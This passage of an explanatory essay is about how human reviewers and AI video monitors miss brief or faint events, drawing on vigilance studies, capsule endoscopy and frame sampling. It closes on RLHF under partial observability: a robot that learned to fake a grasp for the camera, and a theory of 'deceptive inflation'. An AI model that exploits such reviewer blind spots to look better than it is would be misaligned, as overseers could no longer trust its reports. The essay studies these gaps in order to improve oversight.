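Some of these errors may be motor mistakes. A person who has pressed "no" a hundred times can press it again just as she sees the target. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used harder images, closer to baggage X-rays, and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button is therefore worth having, but it won't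 prevent every miss.

In AI oversight, the effect makes reviewers look better in tests than they are at work. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 93% of violations in a test where half the clips contain one. If violations occur in 1% of real clips and the reviewers behave like Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers, they will catch only 70%. In 10,000 real clips, they would miss 30 of the 100 violations, when the company expected them to miss 7. The figures depend on the task, but a test is likely to overestimate reviewers' performance whenever it contains a higher proportion of violations than the real queue.

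### The decline of vigilance

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. Norman Mackworth built a simplified version of the job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved round a blank dial one small step each second, and occasionally took a double step. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double step. The share they missed rose from about 16% in the first half-hour to between 26% and 28% in each half-hour after that.

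Capsule endoscopy can help test whether this also happens with real footage. The patient swallows a pill-sized camera that photographs the small intestine, and a doctor, called a reader, later watches the images as a video. In one test, 16 experienced readers and 16 novices each read six of these videos in a single sitting. On average, the experienced readers found about 48% of the known lesions and the novices about 21%. The experienced readers' detection rate fell after the first video and then stayed level. *New Generation Express View* (Piccirelli, Mussetto and colleagues, 2022) reports the drop as 20%. The novices' rate didn't change, perhaps because it was already low.

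Neither the readers' ratings of their own tiredness nor a reaction-time test predicted who would do worse. Reviewers who decide for themselves when to take a break may therefore take it too late.

### Capsule endoscopy

Capsule endoscopy is also the best-measured case of people reviewing video at speed. According to Beg, Parra-Blanco and Ragunath in *Optimising the performance and interpretation of Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, one examination produces tens of thousands of images, and a significant lesion may appear on only one. Most capsules take two to six pictures a second, and doctors commonly watch 10 to 25 a second, several times the recorded speed. The software can show one image at a time (single view), two, or four (quad view).

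Zheng and colleagues (2012), in *Detection of Lesions During Capsule Endoscopy*, asked 17 readers to watch 24 clips, of which 18 contained an abnormality. The readers used four common settings:

- With a single view at 15 frames per second, they detected about 45% of the abnormalities.
- With a quad view at 20 or 30 frames per second, they again detected about 45%.
- With a single view at 25 frames per second, they detected only about 25%.

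The abnormal images made up less than 0.1% of the frames, according to gutsandgrowth's *Speed matters*, a doctor's blog post about the study. Readers found 69% of the angioectasias (small clusters of swollen blood vessels), 46% of the masses and polyps, 38% of the ulcers and erosions, and 17% of the blood. Experience gave no significant advantage. The best reader found 78% of the abnormalities after having read only 45 examinations, while the weakest found 17% despite having read far more.

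Eric Goldberg, the senior researcher, concluded that "we need to be reading much more slowly" (Health24, *Docs can miss abnormalities captured by camera-pill*, 2012). All the readers worked in the Baltimore area, but they came from both university hospitals and community practices, and Goldberg expected similar results elsewhere.

A second experiment, *PTU-229 The effect of frame rate and view mode on lesion detectability* (Nakamura, Murino and colleagues, 2012), varied speed and view separately. Three experts and three novices watched the same clip, which had 60 images of angioectasias, in nine combinations of speed and view, in random order. They pressed a counter each time they saw an image with a lesion. The table gives their averages across the three views.

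| Frames per second | Time to watch the clip | Positive images counted, out of 60 | Images counted per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 seconds | 45 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 34 seconds | 31 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 20 seconds | 22 | 1.1 |

Quad view at 10 frames per second gave the most images (51), and single view at 25 frames per second gave the fewest (14). Novices and experts did about equally well. The later full paper reports slightly smaller differences. Going from 10 to 15 frames per second cut reading time by a third and the number of positive images counted by 25 to 28%.

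The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, is a reason to interpret the misses cautiously. It shows that readers counted about one image a second, however fast the clip ran. At 25 frames per second, the 60 positive images arrived at an average of three a second, and faster where several came in a row. Some of the misses may therefore reflect how quickly a person can register and count things, and some may reflect how quickly she can press a button. Missing one image of a lesion also matters less than missing the lesion altogether, if the next image shows it too.

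The clip also differed from normal work in ways that should have made the task easier. It was exceptionally clear, about one image in nine was positive, and the readers knew they were looking for angioectasias, the type of lesion that Zheng and colleagues' readers found most easily. But readers could not pause or go back, as they can in practice. Zheng and colleagues' experiment had a more realistic prevalence and included several kinds of lesion, but it also relied on selected clips.

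Detection is also low when doctors read whole examinations. In *Artificial intelligence that determines the clinical significance of capsule endoscopy images*, four experts working without AI found an average of 34% of the lesions in 20 videos, at about 53 minutes per video. Four trainees found 25% and took about 81 minutes. A doctor doesn't always need to find every lesion to reach the right diagnosis, so these figures don't measure how many patients were misdiagnosed.

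### Too fast to see, or too fast to notice?

The misses in the capsule results probably include both features shown too briefly to see and visible features that reviewers didn't notice. In single view, each image lasts 100 milliseconds at 10 frames per second, 67 at 15 and 40 at 25. Forty milliseconds is short enough that strong masking can prevent people from recognising a picture, so some of the collapse in detection at 25 frames per second may be due to a limit of vision. However, neighbouring capsule images often look alike, which should weaken the masking.

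Quad view helps to separate the two explanations. In the overlapping version that Beg and colleagues describe, each image moves across the screen and the reader sees it four times. At 20 frames per second, an image would be visible for about 200 milliseconds in total, three times as long as in single view at 15 frames per second. Zheng and colleagues' readers still found only about 45% of the abnormalities in each setting. Once an image is visible for long enough to recognise, extra time seems to help little if the reader has to divide it among four pictures. The remaining misses look more like failures to notice than failures to see, though the experiment was not designed to distinguish the two.

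Reviewers of AI systems will probably also detect fewer events when they review faster, and practice may not make up for it. The specific frame rates don't transfer. At 10 frames per second, successive capsule images can show different stretches of intestine, whereas successive frames of a screen recording are usually almost identical, and people follow them easily at 30 frames per second.

### Speed limits for doctors

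European guidance now treats reading speed as a measure of quality. *Performance measures for small-bowel endoscopy* (2025), from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, sets a maximum of 10 frames per second in single view and 20 when the screen shows two or more images. Each hospital service should read at least 90% of its examinations within those limits and aim for 95%. In Brazil, Safatle-Ribeiro, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy*, suggest an average of 10 frames per second in single view, and a slower speed in the upper part of the small intestine, where the capsule moves fastest. Agreement among the experts rose from 68% in the first round of voting to 96% after a revision.

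Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Nakamura and colleagues tested anything slower than 10 frames per second. Their results support using 10 rather than 15 or 25, but don't show that 10 is slow enough. At 10 frames per second in quad view, readers looking for one familiar type of lesion still failed to count 9 of the 60 images.

Keeping to the limits also takes a lot of time. Fifty thousand images take 83 minutes to view at 10 frames per second and 33 minutes at 25. Piccirelli and colleagues write that readers often raise the frame rate to save time, and that this inevitably makes them miss more. Reviewers paid by the clip are likely to speed up and miss more too. One way to reduce viewing time is to use software that selects images for the doctor.

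### The arithmetic of fast playback

For ordinary video, two formulas cover most of what happens when a reviewer speeds up playback:

time on screen = recorded duration ÷ review speed

largest share of frames shown = screen refresh rate ÷ (recorded frame rate × review speed), up to a maximum of 1

When reviewers watch video at double speed, a 200-millisecond event lasts 100 milliseconds. At four times normal speed, a 30-frame-per-second video has 120 frames to show each second, but a 60-hertz screen can show at most 60 of them.

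The table applies the formulas to a 30-frame-per-second recording on a 60-hertz screen. Its last two columns extend the calculation to attention. One uses the 270-millisecond attentional blink from Raymond and colleagues' experiment, and the other assumes three or four eye fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second.

| Review speed | A 200 ms event lasts | Frames shown, at most | Footage that passes during one blink | Fixations per second of footage |
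|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 ms | all | 0.27 s | 3 to 4 |
| 2× | 100 ms | all | 0.54 s | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4× | 50 ms | half | 1.08 s | 0.75 to 1 |
| 8× | 25 ms | a quarter | 2.16 s | about 0.4 to 0.5 |

If the player drops every second frame at four times normal speed, an event that lasts one frame has an even chance of never appearing on screen, however closely the reviewer watches. An event that lasts two or more frames will always appear, but for only 17 milliseconds if just one of its frames is shown.

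Fast playback makes events easier to miss even when every frame appears. At normal speed, a reviewer is liable to miss a second event that comes about 0.2 to 0.45 seconds after the first, a lapse called the attentional blink. At four times normal speed, the blink covers events that happened between 0.7 and 1.8 seconds apart in the recording, so she can miss an action that she would easily have caught at normal speed. She can also fixate on no more than about one part of the screen for each second of footage. These figures are extrapolations from laboratory tasks, and the blink may be shorter or longer with real footage, but any fixed delay in the viewer's attention covers more footage as playback speeds up.

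Faster playback might help reviewers catch events that stay on screen for many seconds, because they could finish while still alert. Mackworth's participants did best in their first half-hour, and a two-hour recording takes 30 minutes at four times normal speed. No experiment described here tested whether this benefit outweighs the drawbacks of faster playback.

### Speeds in moderation and data labelling

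Companies that moderate content or label data for AI rarely publish how fast their reviewers watch video. The clearest figure for labelling comes from *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos*, where videos played at double speed by default. The median annotator switched back to normal speed, which suggests that the default was too fast, at least for describing events in detail.

Public figures on content moderation tend to give the time allowed per item. In December 2021, The Verge reported on a lawsuit by Candie Frazier, who had moderated TikTok videos for a contractor. She alleged that moderators watched three to ten videos at once, with new ones loading at least every 25 seconds. Her allegations don't include a measurement of what moderators missed.

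If the allegation is accurate, showing several videos at once divides attention at least as severely as fast playback. A moderator who spreads three or four fixations a second evenly over ten videos looks at each one about once every three seconds. That is less than half as many fixations per second of footage as a single video would get at four times normal speed.

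## What do models take from a video that viewers do not?

The monitor in the permission window example received all 300 frames of a ten-second recording, but a Gemini or Qwen model at its default settings would have received only ten or twenty, as still pictures. A reviewer who plays the same file sees nearly every frame, but each for only a few hundredths of a second. The reviewer and the model can therefore each miss something that the other detects easily.

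### From the file to the model

Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, describe the process with a short equation:

Ŷ = f(R(X))

X is the original video, R is everything that happens to it before it reaches the model, f is the model and Ŷ is its answer. Two companies that ask the same model the same question about the same video can get different answers because they prepared the video differently. The preparation usually has four steps:

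1. Software decodes the compressed file into separate frames.
2. It keeps some frames and drops the rest, a step known as frame sampling.
3. It shrinks the frames it has kept. In one of their tests, Pipal and colleagues gave models 16 pictures of 448 pixels from up to two minutes of video. If a recording shrinks from 1,920 pixels wide to 448, letters that were 20 pixels tall end up less than 5 pixels tall.
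4. An encoder converts each picture into tokens, the units in which a language model processes its input.

Google's documentation says Gemini uses 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise. A full-HD frame has about two million pixels, so each token covers roughly 31,000 pixels at low resolution and 8,000 at the higher one. If the permission window measures 400 by 200 pixels, it gets two or three tokens at low resolution and about ten at the higher one. A model could therefore receive frame 137 and still fail to make out the permission request.

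These token counts explain why models sample so sparsely. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, or about 7 million tokens at low resolution, and a large Gemini model can process about 1 million at once. At the default of one frame per second, three hours of video fit. All 300 frames of the permission window recording would take only about 20,000 tokens, so a developer who worries about brief events can send every frame of a short recording.

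Some models limit the total number of frames instead. *Dive with GRT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) lists open models with limits of 32, 20 and 8 frames per clip. The longer the video, the lower the frame rate. With 32 frames for ten minutes, the model gets one picture about every 19 seconds. According to *LazySloth* (Mukherjee, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), the frame limits for hour-long videos are so tight that the evidence needed for an answer often never reaches the model.

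Models may also ignore material that reaches them. Pipal and colleagues found that two Gemma models could transcribe English speech well from a soundtrack. But when asked whether the first 30 seconds of a news video contained music, the models answered yes for only about 1 to 2% of the clips. Human coders found music in 72% of the full videos. Music that started after the first 30 seconds is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

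### The odds of catching a brief event

When software samples a video at r frames per second, the samples are 1/r seconds apart. If an event lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one sample falls within it is

P(caught) = min(1, r × d).

A single frame of 30-frame-per-second video lasts 1/30 of a second, so a model that receives one frame per second has about a 3% chance of receiving it. The table gives the chance for other durations and frame rates.

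| Event lasts | 16 frames from two minutes | 1 frame per second | 2 frames per second | 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | 0.4% | 3% | 7% | 33% |
| 200 ms | 3% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 500 ms | 7% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 s | 27% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attentive reviewer watching at normal speed can usually see an event that lasts half a second, but a model that samples one frame per second has only a 50% chance of receiving a frame that shows it. The reviewer may therefore be more likely than the model to catch events that last between roughly a tenth of a second and a second. The model has the advantage with shorter events only if the sampler picks a frame that shows the event or the developer has raised the sampling rate.

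A model is more likely to catch a brief event that repeats. If a one-frame window appears 20 times at unrelated moments, a model at one frame per second receives at least one of them about half the time. But if the window appears exactly once a second, the sampler catches either every appearance or none. Running the model again on the same file doesn't help if the sampler picks the same frames, so two identical verdicts may result from the same missed frames. The formula also doesn't cover frames that somebody has hidden on purpose.

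When sampling catches a brief frame, that frame makes up a larger share of the model's input than of the recording. In a one-minute recording, the permission window occupies 1 of 1,800 frames. At one frame per second, the model receives 60 pictures, so if the window is in one of them, its share is 30 times larger. The window has a 1-in-30 chance of being caught, so its average share is unchanged, but sampling usually removes it and makes it more prominent when it remains. A model doesn't necessarily give every picture equal attention, but a window that fills a sixtieth of the input is harder to overlook.

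The model also can't tell how long a permission window was on screen. If the window appears in one sampled picture but not in those a second before and after, it may have lasted from a single frame to nearly two seconds. If the model reports the window at 0:04, a reviewer who expects it to stay on screen for a while may replay that moment, see nothing and reject a correct report. A monitor's report would be easier to check if it included the sampling rate.

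### When the model chooses what to watch

Since September 1, 2026, some Gemini models have been able to choose which video frames they process. Doshi and Lučić (2026) explain in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* that in the new "agentic" mode, the model decides what to watch, at what speed, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or the transcript. It loads one part of the video and, based on what it finds, can load another part or reload the same part at a higher frame rate. One use they list is finding split-second changes that are easily missed at one frame per second. They report up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% higher accuracy, with the largest efficiency gains on long videos, but don't say how often the new mode catches brief events.

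The chance of catching a brief event now depends on whether the model takes a closer look at the right moment. If it samples one frame per second and reloads a tenth of the video at 30 frames per second, without knowing where the permission window is, it catches the window about 13% of the time, compared with 3% without the reloading. To do much better, it needs a reason to look at that second, which the question can provide. A model asked to check whether the agent granted any permissions might inspect every click, while one asked for a summary has much less reason to do so.

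*FastBench* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models make this choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted questions about fast events in sports, games, wildlife and other footage, and human experts checked them and kept 306. Hu and colleagues let models raise the frame rate while a video was streaming in. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50.7% with ordinary sparse sampling, 52.2% when it chose when to look closely, and 57.5% when people had marked the important moments for it. Its own choices improved its score by 1.5 points, less than a quarter of the 6.8 points it gained with human marking. Hu and colleagues used their own method rather than Google's agentic mode, which can go back to earlier parts of a video, but both depend on the model to recognise, from what it has seen so far, that it should look more closely.

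A coarse first pass can also make the search miss the evidence. In Mukherjee and colleagues' system, one model describes the whole video and a few long segments of it, and another picks the segment that seems most relevant. The system then repeats this process on smaller and smaller parts of that segment, skipping the rest unless the search turns back. A description of a ten-minute segment is unlikely to include an event that lasts one frame, so the system may never examine the part that contains it.

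Gemini's log does not show a reviewer which parts of a video the model looked at. According to Google's documentation, an agentic response contains a "processing call" each time the model requests part of the video and a "processing result" when that part has loaded. In the documented example, each entry has an identifier and a signature, but no start time, end time or frame rate. Developers can also turn on summaries of the model's reasoning, such as a note that it is loading frames to check a slide's content. A reviewer can learn from such a log that the model went back to the video twice, and perhaps why. But if the model reports that the agent granted no permissions, she cannot tell whether it examined the fourth second of the video or never loaded it.

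This is a design choice, because a system has to specify a segment to load it. In Mukherjee and colleagues' system, each search step specifies the segment it opens, so a developer who keeps the steps can tell which parts the models examined closely. Gemini users who need to know what the model received can use the older "static" mode, where they set the start, end and frame rate themselves. Google recommends that mode for frame-by-frame inspection, though it warns that fast action may lose detail at the default rate.

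### Fast events that people catch and models miss

Sampling explains only some of what models miss. In SpookyBench, a dataset of noise videos built by Upadhyay and colleagues, a word or object appears only through motion. To test whether a low frame rate caused the models' scores of zero, they had three people watch 120 of the videos at different rates. People recognised nothing at one frame per second, 13% of the content at 5, 59% at 10, 95% at 20 and 96% at 30. Four models scored zero at every rate. Two models scored zero even after training on 400 of the videos.

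The frames contained the information needed to find the shapes. When Upadhyay and colleagues used standard software to calculate the motion between frames and drew its outlines on them, Qwen2-VL's score rose from zero to 52% and GPT-4o's to 59%. The models could recognise a shape within a frame but could not find it by comparing frames.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the four models in the frame-rate test. If it sampled the videos at its default rate of one frame per second, its score of zero is not evidence about its ability to detect motion, because people also score zero at that rate. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) still treats the weakness as current, though it adds that machines may not always have it. The paper proposes using objects that are visible only through motion to distinguish people from AI agents.

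*FPS-Bench* (Choudhury, Dandurand and colleagues, 2026) used more natural footage. It collected 1,000 multiple-choice questions about fast events in 554 YouTube videos and measured the lowest frame rate at which each question can be answered. An annotator started at one frame per second and raised the rate until she could verify the answer. In one video, a camera flash is absent at 2 and 4 frames per second and clearly visible at 14. The questions need about 6.8 frames per second on average, which by the sampling formula is the rate needed to guarantee catching an event that lasts about 150 milliseconds.

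People answered 72% of the questions in *FPS-Bench* correctly, while the best model, GPT-4o, answered 32% correctly. Slowing the videos down or sampling them more densely did not close the gap. It is unclear how far GPT-4o beat guessing, because the project's website gives the chance level as 25%, but the paper's supplement reports the same model scores for a version with a fifth answer option, where chance is 20%. GPT-4o scored no higher than 33% on events that appear in only one or two frames, such as a flash or a blink, although a person can usually confirm such an event from one of those frames.

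Choudhury and colleagues also estimated the frame rates that other video tests require. Video-MME, a popular one, needs only about 0.1 frames per second, or one frame every ten seconds. A model can therefore score well on such a test while receiving almost none of the video, so a buyer learns little from the score about how the model handles brief events.

Newer models do better on fast events but still miss many. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.7%, a few points below Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures are not comparable with Choudhury and colleagues' because Hu and colleagues asked open-ended questions and gave zero to answers that came too early or too late. They also removed every question that a model could answer at two frames per second, which partly explains the low scores at that rate. In November 2026, the eleven models in *Watch, Don't Glance* averaged 54% on questions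 about a balance scale but 38% on questions about objects rolling down slopes.

In one of Hu and colleagues' example videos, someone removes a wooden board from between two metal rods, the rods touch, and sparks fly. Gemini 3.5 Flash explained the sparks as a short circuit in a high-voltage capacitor. That explanation is correct, but it omits the board and the contact between the rods, and the model could have guessed it from the sparks alone. A reviewer who also missed the board would probably accept the explanation, but noticing the board would give them good reason to doubt that the model had registered the cause.

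Larger models do not necessarily handle time better. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL found 56% of the spatial anomalies, such as inserted objects, while a version a tenth the size found 19%. Both found about 3% of the temporal anomalies. Models often described shuffled or reversed footage as ordinary forward motion.

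### When more frames make models worse

A developer might respond by sending the model more frames per second. When Hu and colleagues tested this, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 32.9% at 2 frames per second to 38.6% at 4, 43.8% at 16 and 44.6% at 24, then fell to 42.1% at 30. They attribute the fall to the model's fixed limit of 120 frames, which covers a minute of video at 2 frames per second but only 4 seconds at 30. Scores fell most on questions about earlier events. But the overall drop was about eight questions, so it may be partly chance.

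Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, found a clearer decline in performance at high frame rates. They asked models to name the emotion in short videos of faces, where the expression that reveals it may last only a quarter to half a second. A model given one frame per second would see such an expression 25 to 50% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL and a model built for emotions both improved as the rate rose from 1 to 5 frames per second, then declined, eventually doing worse than at 1 frame per second. Agarwal and colleagues think that dozens of nearly identical frames draw the models' attention away from the few that matter.

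For other tasks, adding frames hardly helps. *Beyond Description* (2025) tested questions about fine details of physical actions and found only slight gains when Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro received video at several times their default frame rates. In Pipal and colleagues' tests on news videos, going from 16 to 32 frames made almost no difference, presumably because a story's topic is clear from a few pictures.

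These results suggest that extra frames help when the answer depends on a fast event, until they crowd out earlier footage or bury the event among near-duplicates. Sending all 300 frames guarantees that the monitor receives frame 137, which shows the permission window, but that frame is then 1 picture in 300 instead of 1 in 10. None of these experiments measured how often models overlook a single odd frame as the frame rate rises.

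As a compromise, Agarwal and colleagues kept one frame per second, had the model describe what happened in the gaps, and then gave it the frames and descriptions together. On one of their datasets, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score from 0.245 to 0.273. F1 combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The gain is small, and the method adds another source of error, because the model uses mistaken descriptions as evidence for its final answer.

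In the same study, the general-purpose models did about as well when the frames were shuffled, while the scores of two specialised video classifiers fell by about 15%. The general-purpose models seem to have judged the emotion from individual frames, with little regard to their order. But *TimeBlind* (2026) shows that a model can use the order when the question requires it. GPT-5 scored 46.3% on the paper's strictest measure at one frame per second, and 3.0% when the frames were shuffled. So a reviewer can't tell from a correct answer about a video whether the model followed the sequence of events or guessed it from a few stills.

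### Features too faint for any pause to reveal

Pausing a video doesn't help a reviewer see faint features, because beyond a certain point extra time doesn't make a faint pattern any easier to detect. Enlarging the picture makes fine patterns coarser but doesn't strengthen faint ones.

Software can detect changes too faint for viewers to see by averaging thousands of pixels. Suppose a patch of skin brightens by 0.3 levels on the 256-level scale of an ordinary video, while random noise shifts each pixel by about 2 levels. The noise hides the change in any single pixel. Averaging N pixels with independent noise divides the noise by √N, so averaging 10,000 pixels reduces it to 0.02 levels, 15 times smaller than the change. The eye also averages over small areas, but people cannot report the mean brightness of a forehead to within 0.02 levels.

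Software can read a pulse from a video because each heartbeat pushes more blood into the skin, and blood absorbs light. Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson (2008), in *Remote plethysmographic imaging using ambient light*, filmed people's faces from more than a metre away with a consumer camera and no special lighting. They averaged the colour over an area of skin in each frame and recovered the heart rate from how the average rose and fell. The signal was strongest in the green channel, because blood absorbs green light well.

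Even a measuring instrument can't detect the pulse in a paused frame, because the pulse appears only as a change from frame to frame. A model at its default sampling rate can't read it reliably either, because measuring a rhythm requires more than two samples per cycle. At one frame per second, heart rates of 48, 72 and 108 beats a minute all produce the same slow rise and fall, 12 times a minute. If a model sampling at that rate reports a pulse of 72, it can't have determined that from the sampled frames alone.

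Some detectors of faked video rely on a person's pulse. In *FakeCatcher*, Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2020) identified computer-generated faces by their lack of a natural, consistent pulse signal. A reviewer cannot check such a verdict by looking at the face, because she cannot see a pulse in real faces either. But in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) found that newer fakes can carry over the heartbeat of the real person whose video drives them. A detector that looked only for a heartbeat could pass such a fake, and the reviewer would have no way to notice.

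Some models lose faint features. Shrinking a frame averages neighbouring pixels, and video compression discards small changes in colour. Zhang and colleagues' method for handling high frame rates saves tokens by skipping any patch that closely resembles the same patch in the previous frame. A slight reddening of the skin might never change a patch enough for it to be kept. Whether a model could have used a faint feature therefore depends on how its developer prepared the video.

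### Race in medical images

The best-known faint feature comes from still images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) reports that models can identify patients' self-reported race from medical images where clinical experts cannot. The models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

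Gichoya and colleagues then looked for visible differences that might explain how the models identified race. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each gave 0.61. The models still identified race after either fine or coarse detail was removed from the images, even in some filtered images so degraded that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The information was spread across the image and across levels of detail, so a reviewer has no particular spot to pause and zoom in on.

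Later work found part of the explanation in how hospitals take and process the images. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, showed that technical settings influence models' predictions of race, partly because the settings differ between groups of patients in the original data. Correcting for these settings also reduced a diagnostic model's known tendency to miss disease more often in underserved groups. Some of what the models detected may therefore have come from the equipment or procedure rather than the patient's body. A radiologist looking at the lungs would be unlikely to notice signs of either.

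A model may be able to identify a patient's race without using it to diagnose disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models whose internal features encoded patients' demographics more strongly also tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. This is a correlation, but it gives hospitals a reason to compare error rates by group, since even careful review of individual images would not reveal the differences.

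### Useful patterns that look like noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs commonly contain patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs, for example, but that people don't perceive. Tiny alterations to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that this happens because the alterations change those patterns, whereas many researchers had regarded it as a malfunction.

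They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y × f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst small alteration δ that an attacker could make:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

The shape of an ear is robustly useful for classifying an image, because a tiny change to the pixels can't turn a dog's ear into a cat's. A faint texture may predict the right label on average but indicate the wrong one after an alteration too small to see. Ilyas and colleagues called features like this texture non-robust. Standard training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, so it doesn't favor ears over textures.

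They tested the idea as follows:

1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and altered it slightly until a classifier labelled it a cat. To a person, it still looked like a dog.
2. They stored the altered picture under the label "cat", and did the same for a whole training set with ten classes. To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong.
3. They trained a new classifier on these pictures.
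4. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would have been consistently wrong. The classifier trained on these labels still scored 44%, so the small alterations must have carried information that also holds for ordinary photographs.

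A reviewer who checked that training set would have rejected almost every label, yet a model learned something true from it. A feature can therefore be real and predictive even if nobody can see it, so a reviewer's failure to find a visible basis for a model's answer is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The experiment still doesn't mean that reviewers should trust labels that look wrong.

Two later studies qualified this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that non-robust features are much less useful to models trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. The features may therefore reflect how classifiers are trained as much as what is in the pictures. They are also not entirely invisible to people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman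 and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. With no time limit, people chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance. But a slight bias over many choices would not help a reviewer who has to judge one picture.

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared how radiologists and AI models read mammograms after fine detail was removed. For soft-tissue lesions, the models relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, and much of it lay outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. The comparison was inconclusive for tiny calcium deposits. An accurate heatmap of what such a model used could therefore direct a radiologist to tissue that looks normal to her, and she would have no way to tell whether the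 model had found something real or made an error.

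## What happens when a model is trained on judgements that miss things?

A reviewer who misses the permission window in one recording makes one wrong decision, but if a developer uses her judgements to train the agent, the same miss can change how the agent behaves in every later task. The agent may even learn to do more of what she misses, because training reinforces whatever she approves.

### Learning from comparisons

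Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that a programmer wrote. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced a version in which a reviewer watches two short clips and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict her choices and scores each new piece of behaviour. The first model learns by trial and error to raise that score, while the reviewer continues to compare new clips. She judges less than 1% of what the model does. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took her under an hour, while it practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. The reward model scores all the behaviour she doesn't watch, so it repeats her mistakes there too.

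OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early failure in which a simulated robot was trained to grasp an object while reviewers watched through a single camera. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp but wasn't one. Reviewers had no good way to judge depth from the picture, so slow motion would have helped little. Presumably the hand lined up with the object by chance in some clips, reviewers preferred those clips, and training made the position more common. The robot didn't need any notion of a camera or a reviewer to learn this. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

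### The return a reviewer estimates

The robot case is an example of partial observability, the condition in which an evaluator sees only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does under this condition. Their theory has four parts:

1. The true states are everything that happened, in order. Call the sequence s. It has a true return G(s), the total value of what happened.
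2. The observations are what the reviewer sees of it, O(s).
3. The reviewer's beliefs are the probabilities B(s′ | O(s)) that she gives to each sequence s′ that might lie behind her observations.
4. The estimated return is the average value of those possibilities, weighted by her beliefs:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

For example, a recording with the permission window in frame 137 and one without it may both look to her like an ordinary desktop. Because her observations are the same, she estimates the same return for both, however much their true returns differ.

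When she compares two recordings, Lang and colleagues assume that she prefers the first with probability

σ(β × (G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is how consistently she picks the one she rates higher. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if they depended on the true return. Given enough comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs instead of G. It then searches for the policy, meaning the rule by which the model chooses its actions, with the highest average estimated return, J_obs. The developer wanted the highest average true return, J.

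The reviewer's estimate can be wrong in either direction:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaged over everything a policy does, these give

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy, and neither definition requires the model to intend anything. In deceptive inflation, a policy has more overestimation error and a higher J_obs, so it looks better partly because the reviewer overestimates it more. In overjustification, a policy has less underestimation error but a lower J, so it loses real value in making a better impression.

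By the main theorem, a policy selected by RLHF must show at least one of these failures if it isn't truly the best and the truly best policy isn't optimal by RLHF's standard. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so by the equation above its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation is lower, which is overjustification. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

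### Two software logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate each failure with an agent that installs software while a reviewer reads only the log.

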